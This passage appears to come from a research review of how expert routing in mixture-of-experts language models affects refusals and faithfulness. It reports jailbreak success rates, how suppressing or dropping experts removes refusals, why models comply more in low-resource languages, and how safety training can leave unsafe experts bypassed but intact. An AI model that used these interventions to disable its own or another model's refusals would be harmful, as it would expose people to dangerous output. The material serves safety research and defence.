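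### How much steering changes

The table shows percentages for four of the tests before and after steering. In the first, the text contains a false statement, and a faithful answer repeats it. In the second, the researchers removed the sentence containing the answer, so the model should say it cannot answer. The third uses ordinary reading questions to check whether steering damages performance. The fourth steers the model towards safety and measures the share of safe answers to harmful requests that use a role-play jailbreak.

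| Model | Altered facts | Missing answer | Ordinary questions | Safe answers under a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81 → 97 | 47 → 59 | 95 → 95 | 7 → 27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83 → 97 | 37 → 43 | 95 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75 → 91 | 28 → 24 | 96 → 92 | 100 → 100 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 → 74 | 49 → 28 | 95 → 88 | 12 → 17 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 39 → 60 | 29 → 39 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 97 |
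| OLMoE | 97 → 94 | 26 → 38 | 84 → 83 | 97 → 97 |

Faithfulness improved in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and test. Mixtral made the 27-point gain on altered facts, but the same steering lowered its score by 21 points on questions with a missing answer and by 7 on ordinary ones. Perhaps the steering made the model more likely to take an answer from the text whether or not the text contained one.

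The evidence for safety is weaker. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model and safety test, the unmodified model already gave safe answers every time, so no improvement was possible. The 20-point gain came from Qwen3 under the jailbreak, where safe answers rose from about 4 to 16 out of 60, leaving nearly three-quarters of the answers unsafe. Mixtral gained between 3 and 14 points on the four safety tests. No other gain exceeded 4 points.

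These gains came from favouring very few experts. They took 15 in Qwen3, which filled about 4% of the 384 places available to each token across all layers, and 20 in Mixtral, which could fill nearly a third of its 64 places. The models still complied with all 100 harmless requests that sounded suspicious, and their writing stayed fluent.

The role of the favoured experts is less clear. The refusals in the paired inputs came from a list of a dozen stock sentences, and in Qwen3 the single word "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safety. Some of these experts may mainly help to write apologies, as may some of those that SAFEx selected. Favouring such an expert could still make refusal more likely, because an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

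Steering in the opposite direction makes models less safe. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that safety training leaves some routes through a model unsafe, which is close to the rare-expert hypothesis. However, the experts that run more on harmful answers than on refusals may be the ones used for writing instructions of any kind. Shifting a model towards them could make it more compliant even if all of them had received safety training.

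Changing the routing of randomly chosen experts had no such effect. In gpt-oss-120b, the researchers did this to 100 of the 4,608 experts, in three separate draws, and the model still gave safe answers to all 50 harmful requests. A random draw includes both rarely and frequently used experts, so refusal in this model doesn't seem to depend on any small random group of experts.

### An early case: DeepSeek-R1

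Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues had already tested a similar idea in *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025) on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model with 14,848 routed experts. They asked it 756 questions of the form "What happened in this place at this time?" R1 refused some, answered others immediately and reasoned before answering the rest. The researchers counted how often each expert ran on each question and picked the ten whose use most distinguished refused questions from the others.

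Suppressing those ten experts, 0.07% of the total, led R1 to answer about 40% of the questions it had previously refused. Suppressing ten random experts changed about 9%. On a separate set of 1,360 prompts on sensitive topics, suppressing the original ten removed 52% of the refusals, though R1 also refused about 1.3% of the prompts it had previously answered.

Favouring the ten experts had a weaker effect. R1 then refused about 10% of the questions it had previously answered at once and 3.6% of those it had reasoned about. As with SteerMoE, reversing the intervention reversed the change in behaviour, which makes it more likely that the experts influence refusal.

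Suppressing the experts did not reduce general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, R1's average over seven categories rose from 8.7 to 9.0 out of 10. Two-thirds of that increase came from coding, and the test has only 80 questions, so the increase probably reflects chance more than any improvement.

The study is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears. Many of the refused questions concerned events in Beijing or Shanghai, and the 1,360 further prompts were also about topics politically sensitive in China. R1 may handle these refusals differently from refusals to help with weapons or fraud. The researchers also counted expert use only on the questions, so some of the ten experts may process Chinese place names. Without those experts, the model might answer because it no longer detects that the subject is sensitive.

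In a second experiment, Dahlke and colleagues suppressed the ten experts most associated with reasoning in English. R1 switched to reasoning in Chinese on 43 of 400 simple arithmetic prompts, compared with one prompt when they suppressed ten unrelated experts. A small group of experts can therefore affect behaviour other than refusal, though this effect was much weaker.

### The limits of steering while a model runs

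SteerMoE applies the same change to every token, although a behaviour usually needs a particular expert on only some tokens. An average expert in Qwen3 runs on one token in 16. A favoured expert gets the largest weight in its layer and runs on every token, including commas, names and numbers that it may handle badly.

Fayyaz and colleagues found that Qwen3's writing lost fluency much sooner when they forced more experts to run than when they switched more off. When an expert is off, the router can still choose among all the others, and load balancing in training has probably given the model some practice with substitutes. *RASET* (2026) makes the related objection that steering the router is incompatible with the way experts specialise by meaning. Yet every safety gain in the SteerMoE study came from favouring experts, the riskier of the two changes.

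The damage from overriding the router probably depends on how strongly it favours some experts over others. In gpt-oss-20b, Marbut and colleagues found that the four selected experts together receive only 15% of the router's total score, compared with 12.5% if the score were split evenly across all 32 experts. Overriding such a weak preference should do little damage, but it should do more in a model whose router clearly favours one or two experts for each token.

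A later test also found much smaller gains against jailbreaks. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* compared models with and without SteerMoE on three kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | First jailbreak | Second jailbreak | Third jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.11 |

Each figure is the share of 100 requests that received a harmless answer, so each gain amounts to two to four requests. All six changes go in the same direction, which suggests the effect is real, but it is far too small to protect a model. Scores on five tests of general ability did not change to two decimal places.

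The comparison doesn't exactly repeat the original experiment. It describes SteerMoE as a method that suppresses unsafe experts, but Fayyaz and colleagues favoured safe ones and tuned their number for each model. It also comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. It seems that steering can help in some settings, but that its benefits depend heavily on the model, the jailbreak and the tuning.

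Changing which experts are used also cannot fully control refusals. Marbut and colleagues found that part of the signal behind refusal bypasses the experts, and that this part seems to grow when the model's standing instructions include safety rules. They suggest that attention handles refusals prompted by such instructions, while the experts store refusals learned in training. They did not test attention separately, so this is a guess. If it is right, attention could still produce a refusal on text that goes to rarely used experts.

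### Do the selected experts matter on other data and in other languages?

If steering worked only on text like the paired inputs, the selected experts would probably reflect the wording of those inputs more than the behaviour. Fayyaz and colleagues chose faithfulness experts using Wikipedia passages and safety experts using one collection of harmful requests, then tested them on other collections. The results are mostly reassuring. Most of the faithfulness gains carried over, although Mixtral's 21-point loss shows that steering the same experts can help on one test of a behaviour and hurt on another.

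They also tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, in Italian and Thai. Experts selected from English pairs alone affected its refusals about as strongly in those languages as in English. This suggests that the model uses largely the same experts to refuse in all three languages. That counts against the rare-expert hypothesis, because if English safety training shaped those experts, Thai requests would benefit from it too.

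The location of the experts fits this result. The ones that differed most between safe and unsafe answers tended to lie in the middle layers, where routing differs least between languages, so language-specific experts may have little to do with refusal.

However, one model and two additional languages are a small sample. Italian and Thai are much better represented in training data than Bambara, whose routing stayed far from that of English at every depth. The researchers also tested only whether steering weakened refusals across languages, so it remains an open question whether favouring safe experts chosen in English would make a model safer in, for example, Swahili.

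### Dropping experts for speed

Routing can also change for reasons unrelated to behaviour. A company can serve a model faster by running fewer experts per token, since the computer then reads fewer parameters from memory. Engineers usually test how such shortcuts affect accuracy. In *SafeStart* (November 2026), Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether they also affect refusal.

They ran nine models on 472 harmful requests, once with all the usual experts and once with only the two-thirds or so that the router ranked highest for each token. Using fewer experts let models write answers 15–28% faster when handling eight requests at a time. For the seven models in the main analysis, the table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers.

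| Model | Experts kept per token | Harmful answers with all experts | Change with fewer experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 points |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 points |
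| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 points |

Harmful compliance rose significantly in three models, while Qwen3 and Moonlight became safer. The other two models, which the researchers added later, became less safe only when they ran even fewer experts. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by less than two points, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The rise in harmful compliance was not a general effect of making a model worse, since compressing Qwen1.5-MoE's parameters to 4 bits lowered accuracy more than dropping experts did, yet reduced harmful answers by 8.5 points.

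These figures come from an automated classifier, and people who labelled some of the answers found somewhat smaller effects. When they counted only clearly harmful answers, the rise was 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Dropping experts often produced answers that only partly complied, and the classifier counted most of these as harmful. The result is solid for Qwen1.5-MoE but much weaker for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

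### Missing experts or missing weight?

None of the three affected models rescales the weights of the selected experts to sum to one, so dropping an expert also shrinks the total contribution of the routed experts. If the toy layer worked this way, experts 1 and 2 would have weights of 0.50 and 0.30, a total of 0.80. Without expert 2, the total would be 0.50, and the output would depend more on attention and the shared expert.

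Potraghloo and colleagues tested the loss of an expert separately from the loss of weight. In the toy layer, running both experts with their weights scaled down to total 0.50 would test the loss of weight, and running expert 1 alone with its weight raised to 0.80 would test the loss of an expert. Reducing the weight alone made all three models less safe, but removing experts while restoring the total weight made only Qwen1.5-MoE less safe. In the other two models, the dropped experts' specific contributions therefore seem to have mattered less than the overall strength of the routed experts.

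This partly explains why the effect varies so much between models. All five models that don't rescale the weights became less safe at some level of reduction. Of the four that rescale them, only Qwen3 became less safe, and only with 2 of its 8 experts left, when its accuracy had also collapsed. The large recent models that rescale their weights may therefore be less sensitive to this shortcut, but the largest model in the study had only 57 billion parameters.

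### Why the start of an answer matters most

Most of the increase in harmful answers came from dropping experts while the model read the prompt and produced its first token. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful already differed from the original at the first token. When the researchers dropped experts only up to that point, the increase was still 91% as large as when they dropped them throughout. In OLMoE, it was 62% as large.

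They traced the change to the internal direction associated with refusal, which Marbut and colleagues also studied. With fewer experts, the vector for the last token of a harmful prompt moved along this direction towards the vectors of harmless prompts. Moving it back removed 97% of the first-token effect in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Many small losses across the layers had apparently added up, so the rest of the network processed a harmful request more like a harmless one.

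The remedy, SafeStart, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then fewer after that. Harmful compliance stayed within 1.3 points of the original in all three models, and SafeStart kept at least 85% of the speed gain with 8 or 32 requests processed at a time. It also worked with other ways of choosing which experts to drop. One of these, which keeps experts until their combined weight passes a threshold, had raised harmful compliance by up to 30.1 points. SafeStart reduced that increase to at most 1.3 points.

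Because the researchers had designed SafeStart using the first set of prompts, they fixed every setting and tested it again on 889 new ones:

| Model | Change with fewer experts | Change with SafeStart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 points | +0.6 points |
| OLMoE | +10.3 points | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 points | +2.6 points |

SafeStart removed nearly all of the rise in two models but only 56% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It is also less effective when the opening words don't settle whether a model refuses. Under a jailbreak that dictates how the answer begins, Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers was 12.5 percentage points above the original model's with SafeStart, and 6.8 points above it with fewer experts throughout. SafeStart only restores the original model's refusals, so Qwen1.5-MoE still answers almost half of the harmful requests under the jailbreak.

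### A low rank on one token is not rare use

SafeStart concerns experts that rank low on a particular token, which may or may not be rarely used overall. Suppose a layer that normally runs eight experts per token now runs six. An expert that makes the top eight on 60% of tokens, but always in seventh or eighth place, is among the busiest in the layer and would no longer run at all. Another expert that makes the top eight on just 0.5% of tokens, but always ranks first when it does, is rarely used and would be unaffected.

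Rarely used experts may still tend to rank low when they run, since an expert that suits few tokens might often be selected by a narrow margin. Potraghloo and colleagues do not report how often each dropped expert runs overall, so their results cannot confirm this.

The experts dropped in the experiment had the smallest weights on each token, but dropping them throughout the network changed many answers in three models. Several neglected experts with modest weights could therefore affect refusal together. Their influence would probably be greatest while the model reads the request and begins to answer. An expert that starts receiving many tokens only in the third paragraph of a Swahili answer would usually come too late to affect whether the model refuses.

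## Does expert routing explain why models refuse in English and comply in other languages?

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 28% in Indic languages. Dense models, which have no router, also refuse much less often outside English. The best-supported explanation is that the internal signal marking a request as harmful is weaker in other languages. Routing may add to the problem, because text in Indic languages goes to partly different experts, but no published experiment has changed the routing alone and counted refusals in each language.

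### How large the gap is

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. More than half the prompts were new and dealt with Nigerian politics, ethnic groups and daily life. For about 120 answers per model and language, native speakers recorded whether the answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt. The table shows the change from English to Yoruba.

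| Model | Refused | Gave a harmful answer | Understood the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |
| Aya-101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |

Refusals nearly vanished in five of the six models, but harmful answers became more common in only two. Qwen3-32B gave the fewest harmful answers in Yoruba because it understood hardly any of the prompts. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of the prompts and gave harmful answers to 28%, about twice its English rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that a model can understand Yoruba well and still refuse in it.

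The comprehension scores are imperfect. GPT-4o mini surely doesn't understand Yoruba better than English, so the annotators may have marked some of its short English refusals as showing no understanding.

Automated scoring is even less reliable. In Shin and Hwang (2026), *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, one automated judge rated 55.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful Swahili prompts unsafe, while another rated 14.7% unsafe. The gap between languages is well established, but its measured size depends heavily on who or what scores the answers.

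### What the Sarvam-30B study measured

Kompella and Mahajan traced the gap inside Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. It has 19 layers, numbered from 0, and all but the first are mixture-of-experts layers with 128 routed experts, of which 6 run on each token. The model also has shared experts and writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers matched each malicious prompt with a similar harmless one, using pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

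For each language and layer, they averaged the model's vectors over the malicious prompts and subtracted the average over the harmless ones. The difference is the language's harm direction. They compared the directions for two languages, u and v, by their cosine:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 4/(3.16 × 1.41) ≈ 0.89. At layer 11, the average cosine was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Most information about the language had faded by then. A simple classifier could identify the language from the vectors 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18.

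Sarvam-30B seems to represent harm in the same way in every language, but less strongly outside English. The cosine misses this difference in strength because it ignores length. In the example, (3, 1) is more than twice as long as (1, 1). Sarvam-30B's harm direction had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and a classifier detected harm about 7 percentage points more accurately in English. Kompella and Mahajan's conclusion that the gap isn't a failure to detect harm is therefore a little too strong.

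The researchers then looked for the components that turn this signal into a refusal. They subtracted the model's average vector when it complied from its average when it refused, both measured at the point where it gives its verdict. The resulting refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. They take this as evidence that late layers produce the refusal separately from detecting harm. Some of the growth may not support that conclusion, since vectors in a transformer usually get longer with depth. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually nearly perpendicular.

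A gradient-based estimate of each component's effect on the refusal score pointed more clearly to layer 18. The experts there raised the score by 9.5 as a group and attention lowered it by 8.9, while every other layer had an effect near zero. A second method, which measures each component's direct contribution to the score, also found that the experts raised it and attention lowered it. By this measure, most of the increase came from layer 18's shared expert and a few experts in layers 15 and 16. Shared experts always run, so the shared expert's part of the refusal doesn't depend on routing.

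The evidence for routing comes from a separate measurement. For every expert, Kompella and Mahajan calculated the correlation between how much a prompt used it and whether the prompt was malicious. They called the ten experts with the strongest correlations in each layer, positive or negative, its harm-related experts, and compared the English list with each Indian language's list. At layer 11, the lists shared five to seven experts, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.43. (Six shared experts would give 6/14 ≈ 0.43.) At layer 18, they shared zero to two, with an overlap of 0.03. The overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B also peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance level by the end.

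Kompella and Mahajan suggest that expert routing may explain why models refuse in English and comply in other languages. The model uses similar experts to recognise harm in all languages, but the late-layer experts that should turn that recognition into a refusal differ between languages, and those used for some languages may do this badly. If safety training in English rarely reached those late-layer experts, this would be a clear example of the rare-expert hypothesis.

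### Interventions that restored refusals

The researchers also changed parts of Sarvam-30B and counted how many harmful prompts it had answered before the change but refused afterward. They measured the loss in language modeling quality by the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Change | Answers that became refusals | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction at layer 10, at every step | 65% | not measured |
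| Halve the output of attention at layer 18 | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Cut the output of attention at layer 18 to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 times |
| Double the output of all experts at layer 18 | 50%, from only 6 prompts | 2.16 times |
| Triple the output of the shared expert at layer 18 | 0% | 23.7 times |
| Remove the four attention heads most opposed to refusal | 0% | 0.94 times |

The harm direction had to be added again for each new token. Adding it in a single pass raised the probability of a refusal at layer 10, but the effect disappeared by the output. Adding it at every step produced refusals to 65% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones, while a random direction of the same size produced refusals to about 13% of the harmful prompts. In a separate comparison of layers, the method restored 93% of refusals at layer 8 but only 29% at layer 14.

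Halving late attention worked best among the changes whose side effects were measured, and it caused only one refusal among 35 harmless prompts. Strengthening the experts damaged the model's writing. Doubling their output appeared to work three times, but those responses were degraded text more than proper refusals, and tripling the shared expert's output made the text collapse.

The success of the harm direction is evidence against the routing explanation. With a stronger signal from layer 8, the model refused most of the prompts, so its late layers could evidently produce refusals in response to Indian-language requests. If the late experts used for Hindi or Tamil had never learned to write a refusal, strengthening that signal should have had little effect.

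Routing could still have contributed to the recovery. Routers score experts from the vectors that Kompella and Mahajan altered, so the stronger signal may have sent tokens to different experts in later layers. Halving attention at layer 18 also changes what that layer's router receives. They don't report which experts ran after either change.

The results carried over only partly to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Late experts again raised the refusal score, and attention lowered it by an equal amount. Strengthening the experts increased refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, before the output became incoherent. Weakening attention barely raised perplexity, but the paper gives no figure for the refusals it restored. Kompella and Mahajan think strengthening the experts worked less well in this model because it has no shared expert.

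### Are the late harm-related experts real?

Two random lists of ten experts from 128 would share 0.8 experts on average, an overlap of about 0.04. The overlap at layer 18 was slightly lower, which could mean that each language has its own harm-related experts or that the lists are mostly noise.

The method always returns ten experts, even if none is related to harm. With 100 pairs of prompts in a language, chance correlations would typically be about 0.07 in size, and the ten largest among 128 experts would all exceed roughly 0.12. Lists selected by chance would differ between languages, just as the lists at layer 18 do. Reporting the strength of the correlations, or repeating the selection on a second set of prompts in the same language, would show whether the layer 18 lists arose by chance.

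Experts associated with the category of harm had an overlap of 0.117 at layer 18, nearly three times the chance level, so noise alone doesn't explain the results at that depth. The late layers still share some experts for subject matter but lose the common pattern for harmfulness itself.

Bandarkar and colleagues report that in the last layers, two random tokens from the same non-English passage share many more experts than two from an English passage. This would make noise more likely, because if nearly every Hindi token goes to the same few experts, harmful and harmless Hindi prompts will use them about equally, leaving little variation to correlate with harm.

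The late experts may also differ between Hindi and English because the model is writing in a different language, whatever the text says. Chen and colleagues conclude that late layers help the model write in a particular language. Zhang and colleagues found that for the same harmful request, routing differed little between a refusal and a compliant answer.

Even when Sarvam-30B was prompted in an Indian language, 90–95% of the characters in its reasoning were plain Latin ones, and its internal predictions included English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful". The model apparently decides whether to refuse in English, so its routing at that point may resemble English routing even if its routing on the prompt does not. The expert lists seem to describe routing on prompts, so they may miss the tokens on which the model makes that decision.

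### The same gap in dense models

Dense models serve as a control because they run every feed-forward parameter on every token. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three dense models in 23 languages, which they grouped by how much web text exists in each.

| Model | Refusal rate in 10 high-resource languages | Refusal rate in 6 low-resource languages |
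|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |

These gaps are at least as large as the one in Qwen3-30B-A3B, though the languages and prompts differ. So a model can refuse less often outside English even if it has no router.

Dense models show a similar internal pattern. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found nearly parallel refusal directions in the languages where dense models refuse reliably. Removing the direction extracted from English made the models comply in other languages as well. They attribute the gap in refusal between languages to poorer separation of harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their figures fit this explanation only loosely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the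 model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Aziz and colleagues offer a better explanation. They scored each prompt by how far its vector pointed along a harm direction learned from high-resource languages. Harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones in low-resource languages, but their scores were lower than in English. For example, a model might refuse whenever the score exceeds 5. Harmful prompts might average 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 1 and −1. The scores would separate the two kinds of prompt well in both languages, but most harmful Swahili prompts would fall below the threshold and get an answer.

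Adding the harm direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger amount. When the researchers added it only to prompts that a small classifier labelled harmful, and removed it from the rest, the average refusal rate in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. These results closely resemble those from Sarvam-30B, where the harm direction was shorter in Indian languages and strengthening it also restored refusals.

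A weak signal doesn't explain every failure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers had already added the harm direction to about two-thirds of the harmful prompts that still got an answer. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three dense models in 18 languages and also found that harm usually registers, but not enough to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, though, its harm classifiers did little better than chance in late layers, so detection itself may fail in the least-resourced languages. Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba, but they used a middle layer and compared harmful prompts with ordinary instructions, an easier test than using closely matched harmless prompts.

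Dense models, which have no routing, also tend to refuse less reliably in languages whose processing overlaps little with that of English. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, identified chains of neurons in successive layers that help produce refusals. Refusal was more reliable in languages that shared more of these chains with English. Disabling the shared chains in Qwen3-8B raised the success rate of harmful requests in other languages from 33% to 92%, while disabling the same number of random chains had almost no effect. The falling expert overlap in Sarvam-30B could therefore be the mixture-of-experts version of a pattern that also occurs without routing.

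Safety training in English can fail to carry over to another language even when no part of the network has missed it. Shin and Hwang fine-tuned two dense models on about 2,000 English safety examples, so every feed-forward parameter had a chance to learn from the data. By their first judge, the share of unsafe answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 21.9% to 1.9% in English but rose slightly in Swahili, from 72.9% to 75.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the Swahili share fell from 55.9% to 33.4%.

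The refusal mechanism that languages share has limits. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that, in tests covering Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, refusal directions transfer better from some languages than from others, depending on how well the model refuses in the source language. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), languages share safety features most in the middle layers, and in some models the features for safety and language are too entangled for refusal to be universal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that the shared direction breaks down when prompts in four African languages express harm in local terms rather than literal translations. Most of the studies above used translated prompts, so they may underestimate the refusal gap real users would meet.

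Dense models can have a large gap in refusals between languages without any routing, but routing could still widen the gap in a mixture-of-experts model. The dense models that these internal studies examined most closely were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As with jailbreaks, a fair comparison would need a dense and a mixture-of-experts model of similar ability with the same training. If the gap were the same in both, routing could hardly be an important cause.

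### How to test routing by itself

Changing the routing in an existing model needs fewer resources. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this in Qwen3-30B-A3B by adding a fixed bonus to one chosen expert's score in each of many layers. They did not edit the token vectors, and they compared each chosen series of experts with a random one.

In one test, researchers forced a colon from computer code through the experts that usually process colons in clock times. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for random experts. In another, they used experts associated with Chinese words about religion. English religious words became seven times as likely as with random experts, but the model wrote almost the same text as before. A digit makes further digits likely, but one religious word apparently isn't enough to change the topic.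 Refusal might behave more like the digits, because an opening apology usually leads to a refusal.

To test this for refusal, researchers could take Hindi requests that a model answers but would refuse in English, and make the router favour the experts the model uses when refusing in English. They would need to compare this with favouring experts that are used equally often but have no connection to refusal. They would also need to keep the experts' routing weights at ordinary levels. Athmaram and colleagues' bonus gave the chosen expert about 96% of the layer's routed weight, when a top-ranked expert normally gets about 42%. Finally, researchers would need to check the language of the answer, since favouring late-layer experts used for English could make the model write in English and refuse for that reason.

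Another experiment would show why strengthening the harm signal works. At each step, researchers would run the model on the same Hindi text with and without the added signal and record which experts each version selects. They could then combine the vectors from one version with the routing from the other:

| | Original routing | Routing from the strengthened version |
|---|---|---|
| **Original vectors** | Model complies | Tests whether new routing is enough |
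| **Strengthened vectors** | Tests whether new routing is needed | Model mostly refuses |

If the model refused with strengthened vectors and its original routing, the experts it already used for Hindi could produce refusals, and the main problem would be the weak signal. If it refused with the original vectors and the new routing, the problem would be the choice of experts. Intermediate results in both conditions would mean that the two causes act together.

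Retraining offers a third test. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that routers often pick worse experts than others available for the same amount of computation, mainly on tokens where the model is uncertain. Updating only the final layer's router changed results on competition maths problems. Researchers could similarly train only the routers on Hindi refusals, and separately train only the experts. If training the routers closed the gap, the model would already have had experts able to refuse. If the gap closed only when the experts were trained, the experts themselves would be the more likely weakness. How often those experts activated on the original safety data could then show whether safety training had rarely reached them.

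## Can safety training change the routing and leave some experts unsafe?

Safety training can make a model refuse more often by changing which experts run, as well as by changing the experts themselves. When researchers fully fine-tuned OLMoE for safety and then ran it on jailbreaks with the routing it had before training, it lost between half and three-quarters of the safety it had gained. But the training had also made the model refuse most harmless requests that sound dangerous. Using old routing in a retrained model is also an artificial combination, and the study tested only jailbreaks, not other languages or ordinary changes of subject.

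### A shortcut with two experts

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues call this problem the alignment shortcut. To see how it could arise, suppose a layer has only two experts. On a certain jailbreak, expert A makes the model refuse and expert B makes it comply. Safety training assigns a loss of 0.2 to A's behaviour and 3.0 to B's. If the router gives A a share p of the weight, we can approximate the total loss as

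$$L = 0.2\,p + 3.0\,(1-p)$$

With p = 0.3 at the start, the loss is 2.16. Training can lower it by repairing expert B or by moving the weight to expert A:

| | Expert B's loss | Weight on A | Training loss | Loss if the weight on A returns to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 0.30 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| After repairing expert B | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After changing the routing | 3.0 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 2.16 |

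The two solutions look almost the same during training. They differ only when some new input sends the weight back to B.

Gradient descent normally changes the router and the experts together. The shortcut can then reinforce itself, because expert B learns in proportion to its weight, which shrinks as the router shifts weight to A. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) derives this feedback for time-series models with two experts. How far this goes depends on how fast the router learns relative to B. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on B's loss and on the router's score, with p as the sigmoid of that score. If both learn at the same rate, B's loss falls to 0.2 while p rises to 0.75. If the router learns ten times faster, B's loss is still 2.7 when p reaches 0.99.

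The shortcut could therefore create rarely routed experts. In the second case, expert B starts with 70% of the weight on the safety data and ends with 1%, so the training caused its low use.

Training can also bypass harmful parameters in a dense model without removing them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after preference training had made its text less toxic. The parameters that promote toxic text had hardly changed and could still produce it. Many tiny changes across the network together kept the model from using them.

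### Restoring the original routing

Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE to refuse jailbreaks in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, while their method, RASA, updates selected experts and then the router. To test how much each result depended on routing, they recorded which experts the original model used in every layer while processing each jailbreak prompt. They then forced the trained models to use those same experts while processing the prompt, but left routing unrestricted while the models generated their answers. If training had made the experts on the old routes safe, forcing those routes should have made little difference.

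The table shows harmlessness, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless. The arrows show the change from the trained model's own routing to the original routing.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | RASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.96 |

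Running the fully fine-tuned model with its old routing removed 73% of the improvement against FlipAttack, 51% against DeepInception and 59% against Persuasion. The rest remained, so full fine-tuning partly repaired the model along its old routes. Liang and colleagues report a similar fall of about 0.4 in Mixtral.

They also measured how much each method changed the routing on jailbreaks, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.033, 0.054 and 0.022 for full fine-tuning on the three jailbreaks, and between 0.004 and 0.006 for RASA, so full fine-tuning changed routing five to nine times as much as RASA by this measure.

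Even these larger changes are small. For similar distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.054 corresponds to a Jensen–Shannon divergence of roughly 0.013 nats. Chen and Yao measured 0.258 nats between Wikipedia and code in another model. Full fine-tuning reduced the use of the experts that jailbreaks favour by only 15–18%, so it can't have made the model safe just by routing jailbreaks to other experts.

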